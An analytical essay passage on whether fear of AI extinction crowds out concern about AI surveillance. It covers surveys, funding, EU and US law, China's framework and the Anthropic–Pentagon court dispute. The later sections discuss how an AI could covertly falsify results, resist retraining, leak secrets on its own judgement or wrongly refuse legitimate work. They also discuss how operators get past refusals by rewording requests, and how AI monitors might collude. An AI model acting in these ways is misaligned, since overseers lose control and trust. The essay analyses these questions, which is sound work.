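In an earlier survey, from June 2025, the Seismic Foundation found that about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among their worries. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters care little about an issue, officials, lobbyists and other insiders mostly decide the policy. The public's worries may therefore not be the most important part of the dispute. Extinction talk could change what governments do about surveillance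 by persuading a few hundred influential people, even if it didn't change public opinion.

### News coverage and research money

There is much less evidence about editors and funders. *Big bang, low bar* reports that *Nature* and *The Washington Post* both complained in 2023 about a fixation on extinction, and that the question had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. These sources show that extinction got a great deal of attention, but they don't measure how much attention surveillance lost.

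Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think the evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not draw attention away from other harms. They cite Google search trends in which interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as concern about extinction spread. They are not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023. But Trippenbach and colleagues lend their point some support, having found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

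Search data are a poor substitute for a count of news stories. The searches behind Swoboda and colleagues' claim covered subjects such as algorithmic bias and copyright, but not surveillance. A better test would count stories about facial recognition and spyware in the same newspapers before and after the spring of 2023. It would also need to compare them with coverage of surveillance that doesn't involve AI, since editors may lose interest in a subject for many reasons.

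Alignment research has a rich patron in Open Philanthropy, but groups working on surveillance would not necessarily have received any of its $336 million otherwise. A donor who gives to alignment out of concern for future generations might have funded pandemic research instead.

Some funders of work on present harms have also increased their giving. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group known for exposing bias in facial recognition. In August 2023, after the public warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable. Grants take months to arrange, so these decisions may reflect earlier priorities. A few grants cannot represent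 a whole field, but these make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a field loses out when its funding grows but its share of the total shrinks. In a hypothetical case, yearly funding for work on surveillance rises from $10 million to $12 million while funding for alignment rises from $10 million to $100 million, so surveillance's share falls from 50% to about 11%. Swoboda and colleagues would see no distraction in this case. A critic could answer that surveillance work would then have far fewer staff, conferences and government advisers than alignment work, and that this affects whose advice officials hear.

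As an example of such access, Loi and colleagues cite Max Katz, whom a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the funding provides access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether anyone else lost access because of him.

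The two fields probably compete most directly for skilled people. Funding and news coverage can grow, but a computer scientist who spends five years on superintelligence cannot spend those years examining police software. O'Sullivan says that young researchers are making this choice but gives no numbers, and some of them might have gone into commercial AI if alignment research had not existed.

### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

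O'Sullivan argues that companies gain by presenting themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". If people believe AI might kill everyone, they may conclude that only the most advanced laboratories can handle it, and that those laboratories need "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". Loi and colleagues add that extinction doesn't threaten current business models, because a company keeps its profits as long as AI remains controllable, and profits won't matter if everyone is dead. But a law against selling location data to the police would soon cost some companies money.

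Others say that talk of extinction helps AI companies escape regulation. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *AI isn't omnipotent, it's janky*, said that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation", referring to regulation today. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes furthest, calling the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting data on people's behaviour and profiting from it. He says that policy attention and funding have shifted as a result, but he doesn't measure how much.

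As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies turn discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

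Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and that it caused that fear as well. They expect rich executives to influence policy whatever the subject. Tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down the dangers of their products, whereas a company that said its product might kill everyone would invite stricter rules.

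Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about corporate behaviour is weaker. They cite Google's decision to take an image generator offline in February 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, but this shows only that one company reacts to bad publicity. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They take this as a sign that the company suppresses discussion of all harms and doesn't exploit fear of the future. But a company could do both, by speaking freely about extinction in general while silencing employees who know of a particular fault.

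A better reason for doubt is that some industry executives make the distraction argument too, which they would have little reason to do if talk of extinction simply served the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on finite attention, is a vice president at Google.

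AI companies probably have different interests. A laboratory that markets itself as careful can benefit from public fear, while a company that gives its models away has more to lose from rules on releasing them. Trippenbach and colleagues' findings suggest that the industry may gain most when voters don't think about AI, since lobbyists then face less resistance.

Warnings of extinction may be true even if a company profits from them, and a motive to distract people does not prove that they are distracted. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study continued to worry about jobs and bias after reading alarming headlines.

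### Does stress on present harms lead people to dismiss AGI?

Some people who work on AGI make the opposite complaint, that constant talk of bias and surveillance makes loss of control look like science fiction. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test this, because one group read only about immediate dangers. But their article focuses on whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and it reports no statistical test of the reverse effect. Their main result doesn't settle the question either, because worrying about immediate harms could make people dismiss extinction even if fearing extinction doesn't make them worry less about immediate harms.

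The reverse effect, in which concern about misuse draws attention away from AGI, is easier to find in arguments than in surveys. Swoboda and colleagues describe the "Argument from Human Frailty", which holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, and that society already has good reasons to guard against such people. Anyone who accepts this argument will see little need for separate work on AGI, because measures against reckless companies and repressive governments should also cover the risk from AGI.

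This is a good argument for restraining companies and governments, but it doesn't show that separate work on AGI is unnecessary. A ban on facial recognition at protests restrains the police but does nothing about an AI system that hides its goals from well-meaning engineers. If the engineers' failure to notice also counts as a human weakness, the argument becomes trivial, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Preventing that weakness may also require the research that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

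Campaigners who focus on more immediate harms may also accidentally draw attention away from extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking to the public about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI risks in general, including the most extreme. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. The researchers tested which messages people found compelling, so it is uncertain whether those people would go on to support controls on AGI.

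### When the worries help each other and when they compete

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument. In 2025 he praised Hoes and Gilardi's study and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument has also proved wrong about groups that try to influence policy, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

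This may be common, because a politician who hears both concerns about AI has more reason to learn about it, and officials who gain technical knowledge for one purpose can use it for another. Even Richards and colleagues, who reject extinction as a global priority, expect some research on it to bring immediate benefits, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. That work would be useful whether a system pursued its own goals or produced propaganda for a government.

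The two concerns compete when people have to choose between particular measures. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the open release of models could help prevent an uncontrollable AI but might also reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. Such restrictions could also make repression harder to study, since the ASPI team and CrowdStrike were able to examine the censorship in DeepSeek's models partly because the company had published them.

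The two concerns can also compete within a laboratory. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. They mention that engineers worried about present harms might work on removing bias and abuse from training data, which could do nothing to reduce existential risk. They consider the distraction small, but a team with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each concern.

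Agreement is hardest when one side compares the dangers by expected value. Loi and colleagues share the objection that this method lets countless future generations outweigh any violation of rights today. But many people who fear AGI don't reason this way. Someone who expects loss of control within ten years can compare that danger with surveillance by considering only people who are already alive.

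The design of a rule can also leave out surveillance. O'Sullivan notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned civil rights but applied its strongest requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a threshold makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable systems, but it can miss police cameras and databases, which need far less compute.

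## Do governments act on one concern at the expense of the other?

Legislators can regulate powerful models with a compute threshold and add rules for particular uses of AI that the threshold alone would miss, such as police cameras, however simple the software. The European Union (EU) did both in a single law, the AI Act, while American states have passed separate laws on powerful models. These choices matter to the distraction hypothesis because legislatures have limited time, so one concern could crowd out the other even if voters worry about both.

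### What the AI Act forbids

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it stood in July 2026, lists the practices that Article 5 bans. They include social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A city that refused someone a flat because of a low score based on their social media posts would break the ban.

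Other bans cover tools of surveillance:

- Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
- Nobody may use AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.
- Nobody may use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.
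- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban does not cover the police.

The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Those crimes must be on a fixed list, which includes murder, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the country must have a law that allows it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

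Under these rules, police could not scan a demonstration live and arrest people for attending. But they could film it and run the recording through facial recognition later, because Article 5 does not ban identification after the event. The Act classes that software as "high-risk", which brings requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The same category includes AI that police use as a lie detector, to judge evidence or to profile suspects, and AI that officials use to assess asylum applications.

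The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, including for law enforcement. The timetable is now as follows:

| Rule | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance | 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 51–55 | 2 August 2025 (models already on the market: 2 August 2027) |
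| Fines for providers of these models | 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | 5 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for police, border control, hiring and other listed uses | 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 111 | 2 August 2030 |

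Under the rule in the last row, a police force that installs a facial-recognition system in November 2027 can use it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, unless someone significantly changes the system's design.

Outsiders will also struggle to examine police systems. Public bodies will have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Amsterdam allowed far more scrutiny of its welfare-fraud system.

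It is also unclear whether anyone enforces the bans. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that responsibility was divided among many national bodies. The lack of announced action may mean that companies and police forces are complying, or that nobody is checking.

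### What the Act requires of powerful models

The rules on advanced AI depend on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can designate other models too, and a company can argue that its model is an exception. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criteria or the company learns that it will.

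Under Article 55, the company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply lists it as one of four risks that signatories must assess. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

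Arda assessed the provisional agreement on the Act and thought the compute threshold was too high. He also objected to the exemption for military systems. His list of risks is mainly about immediate political harms, but he still wanted tighter rules on advanced models.

### The exemption for national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

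The official justification, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy has a special position under international law. The EU has some power over the police. Guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, traces the bans on biometric surveillance and risk assessment by law enforcement to the EU's power to protect personal data. But the EU has no general power over its members' armies and intelligence services, so national parliaments would have to write most of the missing rules.

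Limited powers are only part of the explanation. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled the exemption's wording only in the final stage of their talks. The article's abstract argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling could narrow it.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does apply when the police use an intelligence agency's system to investigate ordinary crime. But the line between national security and public security is hard to draw, and a government that fears a protest movement has a reason to call it a threat to the nation. Verfassungsblog adds that EU data-protection law may still apply in some of these cases, since its exclusion for national security has limits. That law does not help if a system processes only the data of people outside the EU.

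The exemption that lets a spy agency search phone records for dissidents also weakens protection against loss of control. Suppose a defence ministry trains an AGI for its own use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that put them on the market, so the ministry would probably not have to assess whether its system could escape control, or report an incident if it did. The army could therefore run a dangerously misaligned model without an outside test.

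### American laws on frontier models

In the United States, the states have passed the main laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

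Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Amodei says the company preferred this approach because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers.

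Laws of this kind require disclosures from companies but don't limit state surveillance or police use of AI. That is weak evidence that concern about AGI crowds out concern about surveillance, since a legislature can address surveillance in a separate law. California passed one in 2019 that banned facial recognition on police body cameras for three years. The ban lapsed at the start of 2023, a few months before the public warnings about extinction, so those warnings cannot have caused the lapse.

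The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which are checks on companies. The article describes no restrictions on federal agencies' use of AI, and the accord is not legally enforceable even against the companies.

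Some members of Congress want much stronger measures. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence as "our top priority in Congress".

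The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, denies that superintelligence is coming and dismisses the danger these politicians want to prevent: "The risk isn’t the software. It’s the technofascists." But a legislator could share her fear of authoritarian rule and still vote for the bill, and nothing in the reported proposals would stop the new agency's founders from having it address surveillance too.

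In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not pass it, and two years later Amodei's essay still describes this legal gap as open. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on loss of control in that time either, so it is hard to argue that action on AGI had taken the bill's place.

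### China's single idea of security

China does not separate the two concerns the way Western campaigners do. The word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and officials use it for political stability as well as technical faults. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024, lists threats to "ideological security" alongside the possibility that AI will one day seek power and try to take control from people. A revised version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

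The two subjects still get different treatment. The framework offers guidance on loss of control, whereas China's chatbot standard sets a pass mark for political censorship. The difference may partly reflect how much easier it is to test whether a model refuses to discuss a massacre than whether it would resist shutdown. It also reflects the Communist Party's most urgent concerns.

China is a poor example of concern about AGI displacing concern about repression. The state was censoring political speech long before it issued guidance on loss of control over AI, and it treats both as part of "AI safety". A foreign government that agrees with China that "AI safety" is important may mean only the technical part, while Chinese officials also mean political control of chatbot output.

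### A programme for both dangers

Amodei proposes to address both concerns together through domestic laws that would restrict AI companies and the state. He compares the restrictions on companies to aviation safety, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. A government agency or government-licensed private organisations could run the tests. Officials could then block a model, but only if its risks in these four areas were unacceptable, and with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

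This limit on the power to block models has a cost for people worried about repression. A model that was excellent at finding dissidents but harmless in the four areas would pass. Adding surveillance as a fifth ground might catch it, but surveillance depends more on who uses the software and how than on its abilities, and a government could hardly be trusted to block a tool that it wanted for its own police. For that danger, Amodei proposes rules on the state's conduct:

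| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Accountability for autonomous weapons | Make the weapons respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers |
| Ban on domestic use | Keep fully autonomous weapons out of law enforcement and away from people at home |
| End of the data-broker gap | Stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance and policing |
| Equal access to AI advice | Give anyone facing regulatory or legal action AI at least as capable as the government's |

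The rule on autonomous weapons is relevant to both dangers. Amodei suggests giving a court or legal review panel an off switch, training the weapons to respond to legitimate authority, or both. An off switch might stop a president from using drones against an elected parliament, and might also stop drones that no longer obeyed anyone. Training alone would be less reliable in the second case, because a misaligned weapon's training has already failed.

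If a tax authority used an advanced model to build a case against a shopkeeper, a right to AI advice would entitle her to a model at least as good. Amodei thinks lawmakers could base this right on existing rights to due process or legal representation. He doesn't explain who would pay, or how the right would work if the government used a secret model that no private person could buy.

The programme is less balanced in practice than in the essay. Its author takes authoritarian misuse seriously, but his company, Anthropic, has given more support to the other half of the programme. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing models and a policy framework on job losses, and said it intended to give both substantial financial backing. The measures against state abuse appear only as "policy ideas we should consider", and the essay announces no comparable proposal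 or money for them.

Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It already tests its models, so mandatory testing might cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing, and public trust in the tests could help it sell its products. Closing the data-broker gap would mostly cost other companies. But a regulator could block Anthropic's releases, and limits on autonomous weapons could reduce what its defence customers can do. Amodei accepts that companies, like governments, need checks, though his example of a suitable check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

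### Has AGI crowded out surveillance?

The order of events in the EU suggests that rules for general-purpose AI models did not simply displace limits on authoritarian uses. The Commission's original 2021 proposal already included a ban on social scoring and limits on live facial recognition, and it excluded systems for exclusively military use. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models. The bans stayed in the law and took effect six months before those duties did.

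Pressure to reduce the burden of compliance explains the 2026 delay to the rules on high-risk police systems better than fear of AGI does. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could cite the delay because those rules moved back by 16 months while the duties for powerful models kept their original date. But the delay also covers AI for hiring, education and credit checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The same law added two bans on AI-made sexual images, so legislators were still addressing present harms.

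The last stage of the original negotiations is a less clear case. Governments were arguing about general-purpose models while also seeking a broad exemption for national security, and negotiators may have conceded one point to win another, though nobody has shown that they did. Governments also had separate reasons to protect their intelligence agencies, and would presumably have asked for the exemption even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

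The American record gives even less evidence that success on one concern causes failure on the other, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on either. States have passed laws on frontier models, but these came after years of separate efforts to restrict police surveillance. A proper test would track surveillance bills in several legislatures to see whether they lost sponsors, hearings or staff when frontier AI bills appeared.

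Governments seem to find it easier to restrict companies than themselves, which fits the evidence better than the idea that they act on one concern at the expense of the other. The EU regulates both police surveillance and powerful models but exempts national security. California requires companies to prepare for loss of control but leaves out lawful federal activity. China demands obedience from chatbot companies but allows no independent court or newspaper to restrain the Party.

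This pattern leaves a gap that matters for both concerns. If a European defence ministry ran a programme like the fictional Project Prometheus purely for military use, the AI Act would probably not require it to allow outside testing. Without that testing, a hidden loyalty to the programme's director or a hidden goal of the AI's own could go unnoticed.

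## Would making AI obedient help authoritarian rulers?

A military AI system with no secret loyalty or goal of its own could pass every outside test and still carry out an order to spy on its commanders' political opponents. Better alignment, in the sense of making AI do what its operators intend, reduces the risk that AI will escape control but also makes it more useful to an operator with bad intentions.

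### Why disobedient officials matter

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warns of a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter" in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory. A president who wanted to harass opponents with audits by the IRS, the American tax authority, would need its staff to cooperate. Some of them might leak the plan, report it or resign, but AI agents doing the same job would not.

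A simplified calculation shows how much protection a large staff can give. Suppose the audits need 1,000 officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 10 officials need to know, that chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real officials influence and frighten one another, and a regime can choose loyal ones, so a secret shared by 1,000 officials is far more likely to hold than the first figure suggests, but still much less likely to hold than one shared by 10.

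Training AI to refuse abusive orders would not fully replace the human officials who might have refused them. Copies of one model share the same training, so they will probably all refuse an order or all accept it. An operator can also reword a rejected request and give it to a copy that has no memory of the first attempt. If a model refuses an abusive request 95% of the time, and the operator tries 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

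### When refusal becomes loss of control

An AI that refuses an order on its own judgement acts against human instructions, which is also what people fear from a misaligned AI. The danger depends on how it refuses. If it openly declines the task, people lose its help but keep control, since they can do the work themselves, use another model or switch it off. An AI that pretended to comply while falsifying the results, or prevented people from shutting it down, would take some of that control away, even if it was right about the order. Observers might not be able to tell whether it had resisted because the order was unjust or because its goals were faulty.

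A developer could therefore aim for a model that openly declines abusive orders but never deceives its operators or resists correction, including retraining. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because a ruler who controls the training can remove the refusals. A model that resisted retraining would be harder for the ruler to misuse, but also harder for engineers to repair if it turned out to be misaligned.

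A model that refuses a request because its developer trained it to is also obeying the developer. If a company trains its model to decline surveillance work and a government agency orders that work, the model can obey only one of them. A description of an AI as "obedient" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose instructions take priority and who can change them.

### An order to list the critics

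Suppose an agency buys location records and login data from brokers. It orders an AI system to match the data with anonymous social media accounts that criticise the government and list the owners' names and addresses.

Anthropic's answer is partly to give the model values that would make it decline. In its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have, the company tells Claude not to assist illegitimate concentrations of power. If the training worked and Claude understood what the list was for, Claude would refuse to compile it. The refusal would not depend on a judge or journalist first discovering the order, or on Congress having already banned such lists.

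Barak shares the constitution's aim but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a seizure of power is doomed to fail. A human employee can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, whereas a model in a classified facility has very little information about events outside. The agency could exploit this by asking one copy to match logins to names for a fraud inquiry and another to sort posts by their attitude to the government, then combining the results in an ordinary database, so that neither copy would see a list of critics. A model could also wrongly refuse legitimate work, because police tracing anonymous threats against a judge need much the same matching.

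Barak also objects on democratic grounds. He thinks Edward Snowden's revelations improved civil liberties in the United States, but he would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaked classified information on its own judgement, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to design one. This is a better argument against leaking than against refusing, since a model could refuse to compile the list without publishing anything. But Barak expects strong pressure for models that refuse less in classified work, where users need clear and predictable rules. He works for one of Anthropic's competitors, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

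Barak would rather use AI to watch the officials. In the case of the list, a separate model could read the agency's requests and alert a court or a congressional committee. Officials could not hide the order in a large volume of paperwork, because the monitor could read all of it. Its operators could also erase its memory afterwards, so they might safely give it more secrets than they would give a human inspector. He wants the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems too, so they can examine what the government does.

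This depends on trustworthy monitors. Barak argues that current models usually fail by misunderstanding a task or doing it the wrong way, and do not covertly pursue unrelated goals. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and infers that a model assigned to watch another would not conspire with it. He accepts that more capable systems might begin to scheme. The government's AI and its monitor might then fail together, so restraining rulers this way relies on some success in preventing misalignment.

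The monitor also relies on institutions that can act on its alerts. Barak himself says that American courts and legislators have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. A president who had already dismissed the inspectors and intimidated the judges could ignore the monitor or have someone switch it off.

Another approach is to build systems that answer to law and courts. Amodei, for example, has proposed giving a court an off switch for autonomous weapons. In the case of the list, the system might refuse to attach names to anonymous accounts until a judge had issued a warrant. The company would not choose the rule, and the model would not have to decide which uses of power were legitimate.

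An AI that obeys the law may still assist abuse, because the law may permit it. If an agency can buy the records without a warrant, a law-abiding system would not require one. The US Privacy Act limits the records that federal agencies keep on how people exercise their right to free speech, but it exempts authorised law enforcement, so an agency might get around this limit by describing its critics as suspects. In China, an AI that obeyed the law would help the censors.

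A country could use all of these safeguards at once. The agency would then have to deceive the model, the monitor and probably a judge. But someone would still have to decide which safeguards a government must accept when it buys AI, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this in court in 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

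Anthropic gave military users more freedom than the public. By January 2026, its terms let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these terms were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

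In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

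Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using this law would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

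Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

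### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Lin heard the one in San Francisco, which also challenged the wider orders by Trump and Hegseth. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the Washington case through its filings.

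| Date in 2026 | San Francisco: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Washington: 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government acted unlawfully | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

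The April decision concerned what should happen while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the second mattered more.

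In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. The statute in her case is about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic provided undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had even kept discussing work with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

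Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and her ruling did not require it to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. She objected to the punishment that went beyond choosing another supplier.

In early September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling had not removed the designation under the other statute, so he wasn't necessarily defying her. The Washington court upheld that designation three weeks later.

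The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

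The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions about AI. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's account of the same events, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and his department complained about its conduct in the press. But the Washington court was reviewing a narrower measure, and it did not restore the government-wide ban.

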